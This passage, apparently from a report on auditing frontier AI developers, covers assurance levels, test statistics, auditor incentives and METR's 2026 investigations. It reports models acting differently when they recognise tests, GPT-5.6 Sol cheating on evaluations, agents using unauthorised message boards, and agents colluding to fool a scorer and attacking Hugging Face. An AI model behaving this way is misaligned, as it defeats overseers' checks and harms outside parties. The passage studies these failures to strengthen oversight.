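The auditor may examine the wrong model. Developers keep research versions, previews for partners, custom models for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A clean audit of the flagship model provides little information about any of these.

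A developer may also change the system around a model without changing the model itself. If it connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter the day after the audit, the system in use is no longer the one the auditor tested.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a conversation but carry it out as an agent that works through a long series of small steps. Strong controls can also make a model with bad tendencies fairly safe to use.

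A company may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor found effective.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Hardware records show how much computing a developer has used. If the developer cannot account for a large share of it, it may not understand its own activities, or it may be training a model it has not disclosed. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

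The scheme covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. It assumes that developers keep their weights secret, so only part of it suits a company such as Moonshot, which publishes its weights.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor relies less on what the company says.

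| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; a company's selection of its best test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Faults in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
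| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models; power to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that the designers had never thought of |

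In the server example, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly depend on the company to mention the two escapes. An AAL-2 auditor might find them in a sample of the logs. An AAL-3 auditor would have continuous access to the records and could follow the decision to launch as the executives made it. AAL-4 is meant for a company that would falsify the log. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

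For now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, given early investment.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the $3 billion delay in the earlier example. A shortage of skilled auditors and the company's fear of exposing its secrets are likely to be bigger obstacles than the fee.

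The levels are still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues call them preliminary sketches, and nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would get more of it if governments adopted the scheme.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic set out its own scale for what outsiders may see and say. It has three tiers, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA.

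| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Redaction | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval | Anthropic can redact; the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture (the design of its network). METR's access looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-3 under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, because it still has fixed limits.

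Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. At tier 1, by contrast, a company could block publication of a critical report, and the public might never learn that it existed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should read it on the public's behalf and publish reasoned conclusions. This approach is sensible, but readers then have to trust the evaluator's reasoning without being able to follow it. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish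 its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered.

In November, OpenAI announced different terms for different evaluators. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research has six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce, which is examining OpenAI's alignment tests, cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

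Zvi acknowledges that these projects are useful but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and none of them has the job of checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

### What a clean test shows

Even an auditor with ideal access has to draw conclusions from a limited number of tests. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 tasks, perhaps by leaving its sealed environment. Each test then has a 99.9 per cent chance of showing no failure, so an auditor who runs 300 independent tests has about a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing the fault.

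An auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A model that failed at that rate would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If the model fails once, the auditor needs about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure, to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

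A model that passes all 3,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If customers give it a million tasks a day, that means 1,000 failures every day. This may be tolerable if the model is misspelling names, but not if it is copying passwords.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. An auditor who runs thirty tasks a hundred times each has 3,000 results, but if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the task, those results provide little more information than thirty tests would. Thirty tests would miss a 1-in-1,000 fault 97 per cent of the time.

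The tests must also resemble real use. If a model misbehaves in one out of ten tasks in which it comes across an administrator's password, and such tasks make up 1 per cent of its work, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Even three million tests will not reveal this fault if none of them contains a password. But an auditor who suspects the problem and includes a password in every test has a 95 per cent chance of catching it within 29 tests. Choosing the right tests can therefore help more than running additional ones, as with the pollution inspections in Gujarat.

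### When the model recognises the test

The calculation is even less reliable if the model behaves differently under test. Suppose the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at its usual rate of 1 in 1,000 in the rest. The auditor's 3,000 tests are then only as informative as 300, and have a 74 per cent chance of missing the fault. If the model recognises every test, running more tests will not reveal the fault.

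There is good evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then.

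Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models adjust to their audience, based on experiments that kept the tasks the same but changed who the model thought was asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, after longer and more critical reasoning. This is not quite the same as recognising a test, though AI company employees are the people most likely to be running one.

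Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do so visibly, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. When METR reviewed the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low but worried that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

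A mistaken belief can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real organisations. An auditor therefore needs to know what a model believes about its situation as well as what it does.

Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could address both concerns by using records of real work to check whether a model acts as it did under test, and building artificial tests for dangers that have not yet come up. Under Anthropic's rules, METR cannot see customer data, which limits the use of real records. Records of Anthropic's own use of its models could partly fill the gap, but employees may use a model differently from customers.

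### Slow audits and false comfort

Critics of auditing say that models change faster than anyone can examine them, and the timing of one METR review supports this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier.

There are also too few auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can check that role's work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In his experience, a small team finds real faults in the areas it has time to reach and leaves the others unexamined.

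Auditors can use AI agents to read some of the records, but the agents can make mistakes. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on agents to analyse the records. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

Brundage and colleagues reply that standards should fix the aims of an audit and leave the methods free to change. They also want auditors to automate what they can and to follow a developer's work continuously. METR has already done some work that can remain useful after a model is replaced. In March it spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and in October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from another organisation. A developer may keep the same monitoring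 system through several models, so repairing it can also protect against future models. Such repairs don't help with dangers that nobody has thought to monitor.

A pass could also make people feel safer than they are. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers could work to satisfy the auditor's measure instead of reducing the risk behind it. To counter this, they want every report to state its assurance level and what the audit excluded. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that a developer should admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Readers would then see that experts with the same access can reach different conclusions.

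Careful wording may not be enough, because a company can still advertise that it has passed an independent audit and put the exclusions in the small print. Brundage and colleagues even count wider use of AI in high-stakes work among the benefits of auditing. If an audit led to repairs that halved a model's failure rate, and reassured hospitals and banks then gave it three times as many tasks, the number of failures would rise by half. The extra use may still be worthwhile, but customers can judge that only if the auditor tells them roughly how often the model might fail, in which tasks, and for which version.

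## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

Customers can learn how often a model might fail only if the auditor is willing to report bad results. An auditor whom the developer hires and pays has a financial reason to withhold them.

### The price of an honest fail

Take an audit firm that cares only about money and has found a serious fault in a model. If it fails the model, it may lose the client. If it passes the model, somebody may later expose the false pass, and the firm could then face fines, lawsuits and the loss of other clients. It reports the fault only if

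*p* × *C* > *q* × *B*

where *p* is the chance that somebody exposes a false pass, *C* is what exposure would cost the auditor, *q* is the chance that an honest fail loses the client, and *B* is the business that would go with it.

In a hypothetical case, the developer pays $2 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the work for five years, so the total fees, *B*, are $10 million. If the auditor honestly fails the model, it has a 40 per cent chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $4 million. Outsiders catch 5 per cent of false passes, and being caught costs $20 million, so the expected cost of a false pass is $1 million. The false pass is $3 million cheaper, so the auditor passes the model.

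A third party could assign the auditor and forbid the developer to replace it. The auditor would then no longer risk losing $4 million by reporting the fault, so the expected penalty of $1 million would be enough to keep it honest. Alternatively, a second team could repeat some of the auditor's work. If that exposed 25 per cent of false passes, the expected penalty would rise to $5 million, and the auditor would report the fault despite the risk of being dismissed. Raising the penalty alone would be harder, because with only 5 per cent of false passes caught, it would have to exceed $80 million, which a small audit firm could not pay.

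Even when auditors are assigned, somebody has to check their work, because an auditor can also save money by not doing it. If proper tests cost $1.2 million of the $2 million fee, an assigned auditor could skip them, pass the model and keep the $1.2 million, even if the model was certain to have a fault.

Most auditors care about more than money, and many would report the fault anyway. The calculation shows only the direction and size of their financial incentive.

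### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how auditors respond to such incentives comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers also tested more frequent pollution inspections. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

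Audit prices were so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plant owners said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes:

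- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

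Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as above the legal limit, but 59 per cent were above it in the repeat readings. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat readings. Many auditors had evidently made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

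The new rules cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. This result also counts against a psychological theory, discussed by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors close to a client cannot be impartial however hard they try. Auditors still reported some false readings under the new rules, putting 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat checks.

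About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

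The dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of the regulator's drastic penalties, made most of the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Honest audits therefore reduced harm only where somebody was likely to act on them.

### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes made auditors honest, because the researchers introduced assignment, central payment and repeat checks together and had too few plants to test each one separately.

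They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can pick a lenient one. Repeat checks on their own have the same weakness, since a reputation for leniency still wins clients. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements may not take them. And a well-paid auditor whose work nobody checks can accept a bribe on top of the fee.

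The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at those plants in the same season could have contributed. A government that adopted only one or two of the changes could not count on an 80 per cent improvement.

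Parts of the reform would suit AI well. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, much as the colleges repeated the smoke readings. The team could less easily settle whether a company's safeguards are good enough, because two competent auditors may disagree about that in good faith. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment, while AI has only a few organisations able to examine a frontier developer in depth. But the benefit comes mainly from taking the choice away from the developer, which an official could also do by picking the most suitable auditor.

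### Bond ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had much the same arrangement as Gujarat's auditors, with far more money involved. An agency grades how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the seller of the bond usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears the same could happen with AI audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

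Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how payment affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

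Neither study was an experiment, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. The first is still troubling because it suggests that the agency employed people who knew better, so hiring more experts would not have solved the problem.

In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to take payment upfront. An agency paid in advance has less to fear from giving one low rating, but it can still lose the next job. Upfront payment would barely reduce the $4 million at stake in the invented case, because most of that is fees for future years. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

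### What AI evaluators have to lose

Several of the best-known AI evaluators are non-profits, and some avoid taking money from developers. METR relies on donations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and that OpenAI did not pay it for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. METR discloses that companies have given it access and free use of their models, and its head, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that several do so even when METR is not evaluating them. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, listed companies' willingness to give access as one of the factors that would determine how much auditing METR did. In the inequality, lost access replaces lost fees. Losing access may be worse for an auditor,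 because it can replace the income from a client, but only that client can give it access to the client's unreleased models.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account, reported by Jefferson Public Radio, is second-hand and names nobody, but one would expect this worry given the evaluators' incentives.

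For this reason, some researchers would not call these organisations third parties. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) classes evaluators under contract with the developer as "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for those with no contract. Researchers without a contract don't risk losing a client, but they usually see only the public product. The deep access needed for a useful audit nearly always comes with an agreement that the developer can decline to renew.

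A developer can also use such an agreement to influence who evaluates its systems and whom they talk to. Under its November 2026 programme, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside team, according to Mother Jones. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

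Employees may be wary of talking anyway. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. According to CNBC, one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are afraid, evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

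### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the conditions such evaluators need. More than 200 researchers and evaluators eventually signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI.

Several of the conditions concern money. The signatories want no frontier developer to own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. They also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can be confident of keeping after they publish unfavourable findings. In the inequality, such funding would bring *q*, the chance that an auditor loses its income because of an honest fail, close to zero. The letter does not specify who would provide the funding.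 Many of the signatories run organisations that would receive it, so they have an interest in the answer, but this does not make the conditions wrong.

On the same day, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The choice fits the letter badly. Anthropic is paying for the work itself, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. They were already commercial partners. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) describes a multi-year alliance with its own business group, centred on Anthropic's programming tool.

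An auditor can earn far more from other business than from the audit fee. If the auditor in the invented case also earned $30 million a year from work connected with the developer, it would have $160 million to lose over five years, and a 40 per cent chance of losing it would be an expected loss of $64 million. Even if a second team caught a quarter of false passes, the penalty would have to exceed $256 million to outweigh that. However, a large consulting firm has many other clients who might leave after a scandal, so it would lose more from exposure than a small non-profit would. Anthropic has also kept the arrangement non-exclusive and since admitted METR, which uses its own money.

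Relying on donations does not guarantee independence either. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the forum's twelve member organisations. It describes a network in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer, advised Transluce at its founding, and co-founded a company that insures AI risks.

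Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: would a reasonable outsider who knew all the details trust an assessment materially less? He asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the charities that paid for checks on those companies. He does not show that a donor has changed a finding, and says his concern is the structure and how it looks to the public. The direction of any bias is also hard to guess, because a donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer a favorable report, while one who gives because he fears AI might prefer an alarming one.

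### Pooling the money

If neither fees nor donations are satisfactory, developers could pay into a common fund. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, would help start with money from its founding members. Siegel-Singh favours a pool that governments also pay into. Anthropic accepts that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources" and attributes its payments to Accenture to the urgency of the work.

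On the Gujarat researchers' reasoning, paying auditors from such a fund would not make them independent if each developer still chose its own. The developer could pick a lenient auditor and drop a strict one, so the auditor's income would still depend on pleasing the developer. Somebody else has to choose, as the state would under a Californian proposal. A fund that the developers' association controlled would be a doubtful choice for this role, because the people choosing the auditors would answer to the companies under audit.

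A voluntary pool is also fragile when it has few members. If six companies contributed equally, one that left after a bad report would cut the budget by a sixth. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since six audits at $2 million each would total $12 million a year.

Companies may cooperate less when audits are compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. An auditor whom a company did not choose may get only the documents it is entitled to. But Gujarat's plants did not choose their auditors either, and the reports there became more accurate, so the loss of goodwill need not outweigh the gain in honesty. That loss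 could matter more in AI, where auditors rely heavily on staff to explain what they are looking at.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Several bills would have governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that developers would typically select and pay. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which helped draft one of the bills, told CNBC that without government oversight such auditors might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep clients. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the bills leave that incentive in place. The threat of losing a licence discourages false passes, but the developer still controls the auditor's income. LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judged the risk would lose money if they got it wrong.

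This works only if developers owe money for the harm they cause. According to Noema, ordinary American law makes them liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. Few precautions in frontier AI are well established, so a victim could easily lose. Stricter liability would remove that obstacle. It would also leave the choice of safety measures to the developers, who often know the cheapest ones, according to the comments in LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

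An insurer that covered a developer for up to $10 billion of damage would expect claims of $100 million a year if the annual chance of an accident on that scale were 1 per cent, and $400 million if it were 4 per cent. If it accepted a flattering safety report and charged $150 million when the true risk was 4 per cent, it could expect to lose $250 million a year. It therefore has a reason to find out the true risk before it sets the price. The developer also has a reason to become safer, because cutting the risk from 4 to 1 per cent could save it about $300 million a year in premiums.

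In this arrangement, nobody has to catch the insurer in a lie, because an accident exposes the insurer's mistake and the insurer pays for the damage. The insurer would probably still send auditors, but they would work for a client that loses money if they miss something.

Insurers are far from filling this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether the safety controls they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but could not verify customers' security or make them improve it. A writer for LawAI, who works for an AI insurance company, concedes that insurers might spread good practice or merely help policyholders escape liability. A commentary in Fortune argues that insurers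 cannot cover catastrophic AI risks until trusted outsiders have verified them. If so, compulsory insurance depends on good audits and cannot simply replace them.

### Disasters too large or too rare to price

Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to count and small enough to pay for. A chatbot giving customers bad advice or an agent deleting a company's files may fit that description, but the disasters that most worry frontier developers do not.

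In the earlier example of a postponed launch, a delay costing $3 billion would have cut the risk of a $500 billion accident from 4 to 1 per cent. If the law required $20 billion of cover, the delay would reduce expected claims by 0.03 × $20 billion, or $600 million. The saving in premiums would be a fifth of the cost of waiting, so the firm would still launch without waiting. Premiums alone would justify the delay only if the required cover reached $100 billion, the threshold in that example. An insurer with less than $100 billion of capital would go bankrupt in the accident and leave victims without full payment. Because it cannot lose more than it owns, it also has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that amount.

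Insurers would also struggle to price rare disasters. If experts put the yearly chance of a disaster anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the expected yearly claims on $20 billion of cover range from $20 million to $400 million. Even at the higher risk, an insurer would most likely go ten years without a claim, so experience would narrow that range very slowly. An insurer that charged far too little would probably look successful for a decade, win business from more careful rivals, and pay its executives bonuses. Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, and a single flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas car crashes mostly happen independently.

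Trout (2024) proposes that government take on the risks that private insurers cannot. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join an AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay a fee for each training run. Independent experts would model the risks, and the programme would support safety research. The state would collect the fee before any accident, so a developer could not avoid paying it by going bankrupt afterwards.

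Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Officials could measure this more easily than danger, and the fee would discourage very large training runs. But if the fee depended on compute alone, a careful developer and a reckless one that trained models of the same size would pay the same, and neither could lower its fee by improving its safeguards. To reward care, the programme would also need auditors to examine each developer's safeguards and report honestly on them, though the state could choose and pay these auditors itself.

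## What have the first deep audits of AI developers found?

Developers have let METR test some of their models since at least March 2023, when it examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In 2026 several also gave it access to internal models, company records or staff. METR carried out five main exercises that year, two of them with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and took no payment for any. The companies' control over publication varied between exercises.

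| Exercise | Dates of the work | Company's control over what the public saw | Outside check of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four developers | 16 February–16 March | Could redact non-public facts or withdraw unannounced | Not part of the exercise |
| Measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol | Published 26 June | Had to approve the post | Not part of the exercise |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | Could redact non-public facts | Out of scope |
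| OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July–11 August | Summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions | None by publication |
| AI research at Anthropic | 12 August–29 October | Could redact non-public facts, but not overall conclusions | Not part of the exercise |

### A warning in May

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies themselves, so it did not have to wait for a product launch.

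METR examined whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed means, motive and opportunity: what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that was very robust against security measures. It expected that to change considerably within months. The report also documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder.

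Less than eight weeks after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents do not quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them, but nobody had authorised them to work together or to attack another company. The evaluators had warned of this kind of danger, but their warning did not prevent the attack.

METR mentioned redactions only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learned a good deal about risk at frontier developers in general but little about which of the four was managing it worst. A regulator or large customer would probably be more interested in how the companies compare.

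### No reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol

A common measure of an AI agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with access to the raw chain of thought.

The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how the cheating was counted.

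| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on the company's own numbers.

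METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company and OpenAI had shared them, which suggested that it would notice worse behaviour too. But if a later model misbehaved much less, it might only have learned to avoid detection, and testing it before release would not show whether it had unless the testers had deep access to the company's internal systems.

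There were soon reasons for less confidence. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the attack on Hugging Face happened about two weeks after the June post. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that the June tests had not covered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, reconstructs what agents did in the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The test used a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, and some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

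Agents with impossible tasks tried to get a passing score anyway by organising large joint projects to fool the automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Redwood Research reports that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task. The agents spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on.

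The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them for two days, then asked them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the evidence. They began with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) that OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

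Because the company under investigation had supplied the evidence, the team needed to check that it was complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. The extra visits also let the team correct mistakes. On the third visit, they learned that a recurring word in the messages was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. They had thought it referred to a phase of one of the joint projects.

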